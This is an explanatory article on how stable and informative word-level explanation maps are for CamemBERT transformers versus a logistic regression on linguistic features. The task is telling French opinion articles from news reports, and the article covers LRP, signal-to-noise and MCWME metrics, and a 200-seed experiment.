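# Word-level explanations of transformer classifiers compared with logistic regression on linguistic features

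## The two kinds of classifier and how their decisions become highlighted words

Text classification means automatically sorting texts into categories chosen in advance, such as spam and not spam. A harder task is telling opinion articles (editorials, columns) from news reports in French-language journalism. Newspapers separate the two with labels and different pages, but someone who finds an article on social media may never see the label. The wording still gives clues, because journalism textbooks tell reporters to cite their sources, prefer neutral words and avoid figures of speech, while columnists don't have to follow these rules. Since each outlet has already labelled its articles, researchers can train a program on several thousand of them and test it on others.

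Two very different kinds of program can do the job. The older kind counts a few properties of the text that a linguist has chosen, such as the share of adjectives or the number of exclamation marks, and weighs the counts against each other. These properties are its linguistic features. The newer kind is a transformer, a neural network that takes in the words themselves and adjusts millions of internal numbers during training until its outputs match the labels. Transformers usually get more articles right, but their decisions are much harder to explain. A common remedy is the word map, a copy of the text with some words shaded darker than others. The shade stands for a word weight, a number for the word's part in the prediction. (Many papers call this number "attention", even for models that have no attention mechanism.)

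In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Bogaert and Standaert (2024) concluded that a transformer's word maps are less informative than those of a simple model on the French news task. The two models produce their maps in quite different ways.

### Logistic regression on linguistic features

Logistic regression turns a list of measurements into a probability. Each article becomes a row of numbers x₁, x₂, … xₖ, one per feature. The model multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant:

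log(p / (1 − p)) = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that the article is opinion, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. Log-odds of 2 mean odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%, and log-odds of −2 mean a probability of 12%. Training finds the coefficients that best fit the labelled articles.

A coefficient is the amount by which the log-odds rise when its feature increases by one unit and all other features stay the same. If the coefficient is positive, more of the feature makes opinion more likely, and if it is negative, more of the feature makes news more likely. A feature's contribution to the decision about an article is its coefficient times its value in that article, so a feature that is absent from the text contributes nothing, even if its coefficient is large.

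The features of the French model go back to Escouflaire (2022), in *Identification des indicateurs linguistiques de la subjectivité les plus efficaces*, who gathered 30 measures from earlier work on subjectivity and tried them on 13,400 articles from the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF. Escouflaire fitted a logistic regression to all thirty, threw out the twelve that did not reach statistical significance, and fitted a second one to the remaining eighteen. The slimmer model was also the more accurate. These are its features, with the size of each coefficient:

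| Feature | Coefficient (size) | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| The pronoun *on* ("one", "we") | 101.3 | opinion |
| Relative pronouns | 54.34 | opinion |
| Negation words | 49.51 | opinion |
| Adjectives | 22.85 | opinion |
| Sentiment words (Lexique 3 lexicon) | 16.34 | opinion |
| Emotion words (NRC lexicon) | 10.39 | opinion |
| Exclamation marks | 9.35 | opinion |
| Question marks | 6.7 | opinion |
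| Semicolons | 6.22 | opinion |
| Ellipses | 3.90 | opinion |
| Colons | 3.74 | opinion |
| Sentiment score (TextBlob software) | 2.43 | opinion |
| Variety of vocabulary (corrected type-token ratio) | 1.85 | opinion |
| Digits | 79.26 | news |
| First-person pronouns and determiners | 46.28 | news |
| Verbs | 13.2 | news |
| Average word length | 3.72 | news |
| Text inside quotation marks | 0.37 | news |

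Most of this is expected, but the first-person pronouns are surprising. Escouflaire tentatively suggests that many of them appear in quotations, which make up a larger share of news reports than of columns.

A coefficient's size means little until one knows the unit of its feature. The pronoun *on* has the largest coefficient and average word length one of the smallest, but *on* is measured as a share of all words and word length in letters. If one word in a hundred is *on*, the feature adds about 1 to the log-odds. If the average word is half a letter longer, the log-odds move by almost 1.9 towards news. Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon (2024), in *Automated text classification of opinion vs. news French press articles*, later trained a related model with 32 features, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In that model, exclamation marks have a coefficient of 0.731 and *on* has 0.001. Different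 articles and extra features account for some of the fall in the coefficient for *on*, but the rescaling matters too.

Bogaert and Standaert report 18 features, but the study they build on, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024, translated from a 2023 French paper), reports 19. Neither paper lists them all. Both leave out ellipses, colons and the TextBlob score, and both add words longer than seven characters, so the nineteenth feature is probably long words. The difference seems unlikely to affect the results.

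A model of this kind is easy to follow even when it goes wrong. Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon discuss a column about the school calendar that their version classified as news. The column was full of digits and names of months, and it contained quotation marks, which count towards news because reporters quote people. The columnist had used them as scare quotes, to show distance from a word, but the model counts quotation marks the same way whatever their purpose.

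### CamemBERT, a fine-tuned transformer

A transformer can in principle separate the two uses, because its representation of each word depends on the words around it. The French studies use CamemBERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. The model turns each piece into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism mixes information from the other vectors into each one, and attention scores determine how much comes from each. A pronoun's vector, for instance, comes to carry information about the noun it refers to. At the end, a small network called the classification head takes the vector of a special classification token and produces two outputs,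 one for each label. CamemBERT accepts only 512 word pieces at a time, so in the study by Escouflaire and colleagues it used only the first 512 pieces of longer articles.

Training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to fill in words hidden at random in text. CamemBERT's creators did this once for all users, with 138 gigabytes of French text. The second stage adapts the model to a task. Bogaert (2025), in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, gives the training time on his university's server as around 15 days for the first stage and ten minutes for the second, with 8,000 articles.

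Those ten minutes of training involve chance in three ways. The classification head starts from random weights, the training articles arrive in random order, and a technique called dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to keep the network from fitting the training articles too closely. A single number, the seed, determines all these random choices, and researchers normally publish it only so that others can repeat the run. Training with a different seed gives a different model, often just as accurate, and there is no reason beforehand to prefer one seed over another. Bogaert discovered the problem by accident when he re-ran experiments with new seeds and found that performance stayed about the same but the list of most relevant words changed.

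It is unclear whether Bogaert and Standaert adjusted all of CamemBERT's weights or only its classification head. They write that they fine-tuned the model "by training its classification head", which sounds like adjusting only the head. But in his thesis, Bogaert calls that kind of model "frozen" and uses "fine-tuned" for one in which the second stage adjusts all the weights. The difference affects how much a seed can change, since in a frozen model the vectors that reach the head are the same every time.

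Both papers call CamemBERT a large language model. That was once ordinary usage, but the phrase now usually means a text generator like those behind chatbots, and Bogaert notes that modern models can have up to 1,000 times as many parameters as the early transformers. These studies use CamemBERT only to assign labels, so "transformer classifier" is the safer name.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

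Attention scores are only one part of the computation, so a word can receive a high score without mattering for the label, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also notes. Many people have nonetheless used the scores as word weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the rest of the network into account as well. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers, where it gives each pixel a weight, and *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) applied it to text.

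In the version of Arras and colleagues, the text first goes forward through the network as usual, and the network produces an output score for each label. The method takes the score of the label in question and hands it back to the neurons that fed it, each in proportion to what it contributed. Those neurons then pass their shares back to the layer before them, and so on down to the words. Leaving aside a small term that prevents division by zero, the rule is

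Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) × Rₖ

where Rₖ is the relevance of a neuron in the upper layer, zⱼₖ is what neuron j contributed to it, and Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j ends up with. Suppose the output score is 4, of which one neuron supplied 3 and another 1. The first neuron gets a relevance of 3. If two thirds of its own input came from the word "scandalous" and one third from "yesterday", these words get 2 and 1. If the second neuron's input came entirely from "budget", that word gets 1. The total is still 4. This is the conservation rule: relevance changes hands on the way down, but every layer holds the same amount. The bottom layer actually consists of the entries in each word's vector, so a last step adds these up into one weight per word. In this version a weight can be negative, which marks a word that counted against the label.

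Transformers break the simple rule in two places. The first is skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) shows that the two branches can receive enormous relevances of opposite sign that still sum correctly. The second is the matrix multiplications in the attention mechanism, where the sum itself can be wrong. The paper's version of the rule rescales the relevances to fix both problems. It also starts from 1 for the chosen label instead of the output score, so the relevances in every layer sum to 1.

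Chefer and colleagues then add a second stage, which the older method lacks. For each attention score in each layer, they multiply the relevance by the gradient, the rate at which the output for the label would change if that score changed. They set negative products to zero, average over the layer's parallel attention heads, and add a term for the skip connection. They then multiply the resulting tables from all the layers together. In the final table, the row for the classification token holds a weight for every word piece.

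Bogaert and colleagues adapted this version to CamemBERT, and "LRP" in the French studies always refers to it. They give each word the average weight of its pieces, so a word split into two pieces with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.2. Unlike in the original idea, the final weights do not add up to the output score and are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the label. The same model and text always give the same map. Bogaert therefore preferred this procedure to methods that alter the text at random, since any difference between the maps from two seeds comes from the models.

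Chefer and colleagues tested the weights on photographs by blanking out parts of each image, from the most relevant to the least, and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. A quick fall means that the method had found the parts on which the network relied. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout (which chains the attention scores through the layers) and 41.9 for an older form of LRP. For text, they compared the top-weighted words of film reviews with the passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict, and their method again beat the others. This second test measures agreement with people, but a network may well rely on words that no person would mark.

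### The linguistic attention map

For the logistic regression, Bogaert and colleagues wanted maps in the same format, and they invented a method for it, the linguistic attention map. It shares out each feature's coefficient among the words that count towards the feature:

Aᵢⱼ = (wᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ) × Tⱼ if feature j points to the predicted label, and 0 otherwise

Tⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and the fraction is word i's portion of that feature in the text. For a feature that merely counts things, such as adjectives, the portion is one divided by the number of adjectives. The weight of a word is the sum of its shares over all features. (Punctuation marks count as words here.)

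For example, if the model labels an article as opinion and exclamation marks have a coefficient of 1.2, two exclamation marks in the article get 0.6 each. If "disastrous" is one of four adjectives in the article and adjectives have a coefficient of 0.8, it gets 0.2. If it is also one of three words from the sentiment lexicon, and that feature has a coefficient of 0.9, it gets another 0.3, for a total of 0.5. The digits in the article get 0 because digits are evidence for news.

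Even for a model as simple as logistic regression, the map does not show exactly how much each feature contributed to the decision. A feature's shares always sum to its coefficient, but its contribution to the log-odds is the coefficient times the feature's value in the text. For example, a feature with a coefficient of 1.2 might measure the proportion of sentences that end in an exclamation mark. In an article where two of twenty sentences do, the value is 0.1 and the contribution is 0.12. In a second article where ten of twenty do, the value is 0.5 and the contribution is 0.6. Yet each exclamation mark gets 0.6 in the first article and 0.12 in the second, so the shading is fainter in the article where the feature contributes more.

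Sharing out each coefficient times its feature's value, instead of the coefficient alone, would easily fix this. Arras and colleagues do something similar for their own linear classifier. They give each word its coefficient times its value, plus an equal share of the constant, so the weights add up exactly to the score.

The other gaps are harder to close. The map leaves out average word length and the corrected type-token ratio (the number of different words, adjusted for the length of the text) because they describe the whole text and can't be assigned to single words. Yet in the 32-feature model of Escouflaire and colleagues, the type-token ratio has the third-largest coefficient on the opinion side, after question marks and exclamation marks. The map also gives 0 to features that point to the other class, so it doesn't show whether the decision was clear or close.

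Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the whole-text features, but assume that the linguistic map is at least as faithful to its model as LRP is to CamemBERT, whose far more complicated workings LRP reduces to a list of word weights. That assumption seems reasonable, but they did not test it. Bogaert also grants in his thesis that the plain coefficients would have been a perfectly faithful explanation (for a single article, one would also need the feature values). He chose the map because it can be shown next to the transformer's.

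### Four meanings of "informative"

Calling one word map more informative than another may be a claim about contrast or about stability. A map has contrast if it highlights some words more than others, such as six in fifty, and a reader learns nothing from one that shades every word the same grey. A map is stable if its weights change little when the model is retrained with a new seed. Bogaert and Standaert consider both, using "signal" for a measure of contrast and "noise" for a measure of instability, and they state that they mean "informative" in a statistical sense.

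Contrast and stability don't measure whether the right words are dark. A program that blackened the first word of every article and left the rest white would have excellent contrast and perfect stability, but it would lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee stability either, because two transformers trained from different seeds may reach the same label by different computations, and faithful maps should then differ. Some researchers require that models with identical predictions get identical explanations, while others, as Bogaert and colleagues report, reply that different algorithms can arrive at the same solution.

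Whether an explanation helps its readers is a separate question, with at least two aspects. Plausibility is how understandable and convincing readers find the explanation. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's output. For an opinion piece, almost anyone would find a heat map plausible if it shaded "shameful" and "scandalous" darkly. But if the transformer relied on the punctuation, the same heat map will mislead anyone who tries to predict its label for the next article.

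The choice of meaning can determine which model does better. Arras and colleagues compared a neural network with a linear classifier on sorting newsgroup posts into twenty topics, and both were about 80% accurate. They then tested how well a separate, very simple classifier could recover the topic from the words as weighted by each model. It did better with the neural network's weights, as the linear model had given high weights to words like "the" and "is". That linear model differed considerably from Escouflaire's, since it had a coefficient for each of some 70,000 words, while his has eighteen features that he had tested first. The neural network was a small convolutional one, which scans short runs of neighbouring words, rather than a transformer.

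## How signal and noise in word weights are defined, and what they miss

To measure contrast and stability, Bogaert and Standaert compare the word maps of many transformers that differ only in their random seed. They keep the models whose accuracies do not differ significantly (equivalent models) and the texts to which all of these models give the same label (compatible texts). This leaves no reason to prefer one model's map to another's, and any difference between the maps comes from randomness in training.

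For one text, the weights form a table with m rows, one for each model's word map, and n columns, one for each word. The entry aₛᵢ is the weight that the model with seed s gives to word i. The logistic regression has only one row because training it gives the same result every time.

### The (1,1,1) assumption

With 100 models and a 400-word text, the table has 40,000 entries, far too many for a reader. The choice of what to show instead depends on how much a reader can take in. Bogaert and Standaert describe the options with three numbers, (t, d, o).

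The number t is how many words share a weight. In an ordinary word map, t is 1. If t is 2, pairs of words have weights, so "hardly surprising" can count towards opinion even if neither word does so alone. The number d is how many weights each word or group of words has. If the linguistic attention map showed a word's share as an adjective and its share as a sentiment word separately, d would be 2. A display of the attention between every two words in each of a transformer's h attention heads would have t = 2 and d = h. The statistical order, o, describes how one summarises the disagreement between models. First order shows only the average weight, and second order adds the variance.

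The (1,1,1) assumption is that readers can understand only the simplest combination: single words, one weight per word, and the mean of that weight across models. Bogaert admits in his thesis that this is an intuition, with no human experiment or literature behind it. The intuition has some appeal because, as Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) point out in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, a reader has to process more information to interpret a distribution of explanations than to interpret one. But understanding more complex explanations is far from impossible. People read polls with margins of error, and a highlighted phrase is hardly more difficult to understand than a highlighted word.

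Under this assumption, every disagreement between models counts as noise. Suppose half of the transformers give a word a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The mean is 0.5, a weight that none of the models gives. A reader who could consider both sets of weights might learn that the text supports its label for two different reasons. Bogaert and Standaert acknowledge that with higher-order explanations, part of the variance might become useful signal, for instance if it matched the different viewpoints of human readers.

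### Signal, noise and their ratio

Averaging each column gives the mean weight āᵢ of every word, and together these form the mean map. Signal is the variance of the mean weights across the words of the text. Noise is the variance of a word's weight across seeds, averaged over the words:

S = Varᵢ(āᵢ)

N = Meanᵢ(Varₛ(aₛᵢ))

SNR = S / N

For example, two transformers might each assign weights to the four words of a text. One assigns 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the other assigns 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean weights of the words are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The signal is the variance of these means, 0.067 (using the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of values). Each word's two weights differ by 0.2, so their variance is 0.02 for every word, and the noise is also 0.02. The SNR is 0.067/0.02, or about 3.3.

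An SNR below 1 means that a word's weight typically varies more from seed to seed than the mean weights vary from word to word. Bogaert and Standaert measured about 0.25 for CamemBERT. The ratio also determines how many models one has to train to get a usable mean map. Averaging over m models reduces the noise from N to N/m, so at an SNR of 0.25, four models bring the noise down to the size of the signal, and forty bring it down to a tenth of the signal. Training that many models is practical when fine-tuning takes ten minutes, but much less so when it takes days.

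The variance of the mean weights counts as information because it measures the contrast of the mean map, and it is 0 when every word has the same mean weight. It also addresses a concern from the first study by Bogaert and colleagues, that all possible maps might be equally likely, which would make choosing one completely arbitrary. If they were equally likely, the mean map would lose contrast as more models were included and the signal would approach 0, so a signal clearly above 0 rules out that possibility.

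Still, a flat map can be the right one. If a columnist's tone runs through the whole article, a transformer may draw on dozens of words about equally, and a faithful map will have little contrast. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) makes a related criticism of the signal. In the four-word example, suppose the mean weights were closer together, at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, with the two transformers' weights still 0.1 above and below each mean. The transformers would agree exactly as well as before, but the signal would fall to a quarter of its value. Calling the flatter map worse assumes that more contrast is better for readers, which isn't part of the definition of plausibility.

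### Units, averaging and the number of models

Signal is a variance, so multiplying every weight by c multiplies the signal by c², even though the same words stand out. Noise grows by the same factor, so the SNR doesn't change. But the logistic regression has no noise to divide by, so signal is the only one of the three numbers that can be used to compare it with the transformers in any detail.

The two kinds of weight are on different scales. According to *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026), the LRP weights lie between 0 and 1. The weights in the linguistic attention map are shares of regression coefficients, whose size depends on the units of the features. If features such as the share of adjectives or negation words were entered as percentages instead of proportions, the predictions would stay the same (leaving aside any penalty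 on large coefficients during training), but the word weights would shrink by a factor of 100 and the signal by a factor of 10,000.

Bogaert and Standaert also compared normalised maps, in which both models shade the same number of words and the weights add up to one. They did this mainly to compensate for the way LRP spreads weight over many words, but it removes the difference in units too. The normalised comparison is therefore the one to trust, at least for texts of the same length. (In a longer text the same total has to cover more words, which lowers the variance.)

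Even after normalising, the signals differ in another way, because the transformers' signal comes from an average of many maps and the logistic regression's comes from a single map. If each of ten transformers puts all its weight on a different word of a ten-word text, every map has the maximum possible contrast, but the mean map is flat and the signal is 0. A low signal can therefore come from low-contrast maps or from high-contrast maps that highlight different words.

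If a map's contrast is measured by the variance of its weights, the average contrast of the individual maps equals the signal plus the noise, minus the part of the noise caused by some maps being darker overall than others. At an SNR of 0.25 the noise is four times the signal, so the individual maps may have, on average, up to five times the contrast of the mean map. This makes no difference under the (1,1,1) assumption, because readers are assumed to see only the mean map. It would matter to a newsroom that trained one transformer and displayed its maps, because much of their apparent sharpness would come from the seed.

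The estimate of the signal also depends on the number of models. With only a few, the mean weights still contain considerable chance variation, which the formula includes in the signal. If chance affects each word independently, the estimate is too high by N/m on average, where N is the noise and m is the number of models. With a true signal of 0.24 and a noise of 1, the expected estimate is 1.24 with one model, 0.34 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred. (If chance moved all the weights in a map up or down together, there would be no excess.) Bogaert and Standaert found that CamemBERT's signal fell as they added models. They attributed this to the mean map covering more words and becoming flatter, but part of any such fall comes from the decrease in bias.

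Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert acknowledge the bias and note that it can be corrected, in the simple case by subtracting N/m. The bias doesn't undermine the comparison with the logistic regression, because it makes the transformers' signal look higher than it is, and that signal was still lower than the logistic regression's.

### Why the logistic regression has no noise

A logistic regression's training error has a single minimum, so training ends at the same coefficients regardless of where it starts or the order of the articles. Retraining with a new seed therefore gives the same word weights, which means the noise is 0 and the SNR is infinite. A transformer's training error has many local minima, and the seed affects which one training ends up in.

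The "less noise" result therefore follows from the mathematics of logistic regression, and no experiment with seeds could have turned out otherwise. This is a real advantage of the simple model, but it covers only variation between seeds. A different sample of articles would move the lowest point and change all the coefficients. So would a different set of features or different training settings, which Bogaert and colleagues chose for the logistic regression by trying out combinations.

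Bogaert's own thesis contains an example of this. He added nine features to the logistic regression, among them the share of discourse markers such as *bref* ("in short"). Accuracy on articles from the same broadcaster rose by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. By the standard he applies to the transformers, the accuracies give no reason to prefer either regression. But only the new regression can shade discourse markers for being discourse markers, so the two regressions' maps will differ, and the noise doesn't include any of that difference.

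The focus on seeds is defensible because a researcher can give reasons for choosing certain features or articles but not for choosing a seed, so variation between seeds is arbitrary in a way that the rest is not. Bogaert and Standaert mention that one could treat other training settings the same way. Doing so might change the results even for neural networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares near-optimal models produced by different sources of randomness. When only the initial weights varied, fewer models came close to the best accuracy, but those that did often relied on markedly different features.

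The choice between a transformer and a logistic regression is also a source of variation in explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes the noise from retraining one class of model from the disagreement between classes of model that make equivalent predictions. Bogaert and Standaert's definition of noise includes only the variation from retraining. The logistic regression always shades the same words in an article, but those words may depend a lot on the choice to use a logistic regression on these features.

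### Equal signal and noise, different maps

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert mainly object that the SNR can be the same for models that agree and models that don't. They show this with hand-drawn examples, and the same problem appears in the following numbers. Transformers A and B are from the earlier example, and C and D are another two with the same mean weights.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
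|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Transformer B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean of A and B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Transformer C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Transformer D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean of C and D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In both cases the signal is 0.067, the noise is 0.02 and the SNR is 3.3. But A and B show the same relative importance of words, since A's map is darker overall but the steps from one word to the next are identical. The relative importance differs between C and D. In C's map, words 3 and 4 are equally important, while in D's map word 4 is the most important and word 3 is no more important than word 2. The correlation between the weights is 1 for A and B and about 0.71 for C and D.

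This happens because the noise formula treats each word separately. Every word's weight moves by 0.2 between the two transformers, and the noise is the same whether all the weights move in the same direction or some rise while others fall. The effect is stronger when the differences are larger. Two transformers with weights of (0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0) and (0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) correlate perfectly. Two others with weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.0, 0.6, 0.4, 1.0) have the same signal and noise but correlate at only 0.12.

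Averaging the noise over the words also hides how it is distributed among them. Four words with a variance of 0.02 each give the same noise as three words with no variance and one with a variance of 0.08. In the second text, a reader who knew which word to ignore could rely on the rest of the map. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert therefore recommend box plots, which show the spread of each word's weight across the seeds. These work for short texts, but Bogaert concedes that they become impractical for long ones.

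### Correlation with the mean map

As a replacement for the SNR they propose the mean correlation with mean explanation (MCWME). One takes a model's word map, averages the maps of all the other models, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the two across the words of the text. After doing this for every model, one averages the results:

MCWME = (1/m) Σₛ corr(map of model s, mean map of the other models)

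The score is 1 if the models' maps all agree and close to 0 if the maps are random. The thesis and Loncour and colleagues both use this leave-one-out version. The original paper instead splits the models into ten groups and compares the maps in each group with the average of the other nine.

Bogaert found existing measures of agreement between human annotators a poor fit. Some need categories instead of continuous weights, and others compare every map with every other map, which takes 4,950 comparisons per text for 100 models, compared with 100 for the MCWME.

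The confidence interval uses Fisher's transformation, F = arctanh(ρ), which gives values that are roughly normally distributed. For m models, the interval runs from tanh(F̄ − 2σ̂/√m) to tanh(F̄ + 2σ̂/√m), where F̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the transformed correlations. If F̄ is 0.87 and σ̂ is 0.3, for example, 100 models give an interval from 0.67 to 0.73. The paper gives the confidence level as 96% and the thesis gives it as 95%; two standard errors on either side of the mean cover about 95.4%. The formula treats the correlations as independent, but with 100 models any two of the leave-one-out averages share 98 maps, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger. Adding models narrows the interval, but using longer texts does not necessarily narrow it.

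An MCWME is higher than the correlation between two models because it compares each map with the average of many maps, and averaging removes most of the noise. With many models, and maps of similar darkness and contrast, the MCWME is roughly the square root of the average correlation between two individual maps. A score of 0.7 therefore means that the maps of two transformers typically correlate at only about 0.5.

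For the same reason, the score rises with the number of models. In the earlier case of a true signal of 0.24 and a noise of 1, the expected MCWME for a long text is about 0.19 with two models, 0.36 with ten and 0.43 with a hundred. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert call the estimate unbiased because they compare each map with an average that excludes it, but scores from different numbers of models are still not comparable. The same is true of the signal, except that too few models make the signal look better and the MCWME look worse.

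The first study by Bogaert and colleagues used a different correlation. They split the 100 maps of a text into two halves, joined the maps in each half end to end, and correlated the two lists, repeating this 10,000 times with new splits. The two lists share the signal, and the variance within each list is signal plus noise, so the correlation should be close to S/(S + N). An SNR of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. This measure is thus the SNR in another form, and it can't distinguish A and B from C and D either.

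Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert point out that the MCWME also has a weakness. Adding the same amount to every weight in a map leaves its correlations unchanged, so Transformers A and B get a perfect score even though A's map is visibly darker. The noise does reflect that difference. Stretching or compressing the range of weights doesn't change the correlations either. Weights of 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 correlate perfectly with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but a reader would see an almost uniform grey in the first map and a clear pattern in the second.

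Loncour and colleagues found a case of this kind with short English sentences. Every sentence in one class contained the name "John", and in the other class a random word took its place. The second class has no telltale word that a map could highlight, and its mean map was flatter, but its MCWME was still about 0.7. The models' maps seem to have shared small differences that had little to do with the label, with slightly higher weights at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. A high MCWME therefore doesn't guarantee that the models use the same evidence, or any evidence that a word map can show.

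The score is also not very informative about the logistic regression. Since only the seed varies, the regression's MCWME is always 1, so Bogaert left it out of his MCWME comparisons.

### Shorter maps and the verdict on the signal

The MCWME has a clear advantage for deciding how many words a map should highlight. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert suspect that readers find shorter explanations more plausible, so they also look at k-word explanations, which keep the k highest weights in each model's map and set the rest to 0. A binary variant sets the k highest weights to 1, so each word is either highlighted or not.

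Neither signal nor noise alone is useful for choosing k, because both change with k even when the models' agreement does not. Suppose a text has 50 words and every model highlights k of them at random. In the binary variant, each word's variance across models is (k/50)(1 − k/50), which is 0.25 for k = 25 and 0.09 for k = 5. Highlighting 5 words instead of 25 thus reduces the noise by almost two thirds, although the models agree no better than before. If all the models highlight the same words, the signal follows the same formula. The MCWME stays near 0 when the highlights are random and at 1 when they are identical, whatever the value of k.

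A common alternative is to count how many of the top k words two maps share, but this count also depends on k. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* measures this kind of overlap for the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features and reports that the values rise with the threshold. Two random maps would share about 5% of their top features at the lowest threshold and 25% at the highest.

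In the third chapter of his thesis, Bogaert reviews these objections and concludes that the signal and the SNR are partly unsuitable as measures of stability. The SNR misses changes in the relative importance of words and is hard to interpret when the noise is small, because it then tends towards infinity. The signal increases with contrast that readers may not find useful. He uses the MCWME to compare texts, models and values of k, and reserves the noise for examining individual words in box plots. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues add that explanations that go beyond (1,1,1), such as weights for word pairs, may require other measures.

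Bogaert prefers the MCWME because he thinks the relative importance of words matters more to a reader than the absolute size of the weights. He suspects that absolute size could matter more for images, since neighbouring pixels tend to have related weights. Like the (1,1,1) assumption, this is a judgement about readers that he has not tested. He leaves open whether unstable explanations are less plausible at all, and says that finding out would take a large experiment in which people review the explanations.

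## The experiment with 200 transformers and one logistic regression

The SNR of about 0.25 comes from a two-part experiment. Bogaert and colleagues trained 200 copies of CamemBERT that differed only in their seeds, and compared the copies' word maps for two short news texts. Bogaert and Standaert then used the same method with 20 texts, and compared the transformers' maps with those of the logistic regression.

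### The articles

The experiment uses InfOpinion, a set of 5,000 opinion pieces and 5,000 news reports from the website of the broadcaster RTBF, dated 2012 to 2021. It is a small part of the 767,204 articles that *The RTBF Corpus* (Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues, 2023) released for research and teaching. RTBF assigned the opinion and news labels. The news reports come mainly from the sections on Belgium, the world and society, so that both classes cover similar subjects. The researchers used 8,000 articles for training, 1,000 for choosing the settings and 1,000 for testing, each split equally between opinion and news. Opinion pieces average 705 words and punctuation marks, about twice the news reports' 360.

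Raw news articles contain clues that have nothing to do with how journalists write. Many reports end with the name of the press agency Belga, for example, and a classifier could recognize them by that name alone. In *TIPECS*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2023) used CamemBERT itself to find and remove such clues. They trained it on the articles, used LRP to find the 20 words with the highest average weight in each class, deleted whatever would not carry over to other newspapers, and started again. In five rounds they removed agency signatures and links to other articles, and replaced every number with the same tag. They also noticed that the model's length limit revealed the class, because it often cut the longer opinion pieces off in mid-sentence, while news reports ended with a full stop. They therefore shortened long articles to the last complete sentence within the limit.

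This cleaning probably made the transformers' maps noisier. If the agency signatures had stayed in, most of the 200 models would have shaded them, and their maps would have agreed more. The cleaning was still sensible, because those maps would have shown nothing about how news differs from opinion, but the SNR was therefore measured on a task without its easiest clues.

### 200 seeds and 100 equivalent models

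Each of the 200 models started from the same pre-trained CamemBERT and was trained on two passes through the 8,000 training articles. Bogaert and colleagues chose the training settings using seed 0 and kept them for all the other seeds. The papers don't make clear whether the whole model was fine-tuned, but Bogaert's thesis describes the models as fully fine-tuned, which largely settles the question. The seed could therefore affect every layer and not only the classification head.

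On the 1,000 test articles, the transformers' accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the logistic regression's was 88.9%. The least accurate transformer made 69 mistakes, while the logistic regression made 111.

The researchers wanted a set of models that nobody could rank by accuracy. They kept the 100 most accurate ones and tested whether the best of these, at 96.6%, was significantly better than the worst, at 95.4%. Their formula is

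z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p)/n)

where a and b are the two accuracies, p is their average and n is the number of test articles. They counted a difference as significant if z was above 1.96. Here z is 0.012 divided by 0.0062, or about 1.94, so the 100 models only just pass as equivalent.

However, the formula is too strict because it leaves out a factor of 2. Both accuracies are estimates from 1,000 articles, so the variance of their difference is twice as large as the formula assumes. The usual two-sample test gives a z of about 1.37, well below the limit.

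The p-value in the paper is wrong too. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are in fact equally good. The researchers use a one-sided test, so a z of 1.94 should give 0.026 and a z of 1.37 should give 0.085, but their table has 0.32. Comparing 95.4% with 95.7%, the top accuracy of a different set of models in the same table, gives 0.32. This is probably a copying error, and it is already in the French original, *Sensibilité des explications à l'aléa des grands modèles de langage*.

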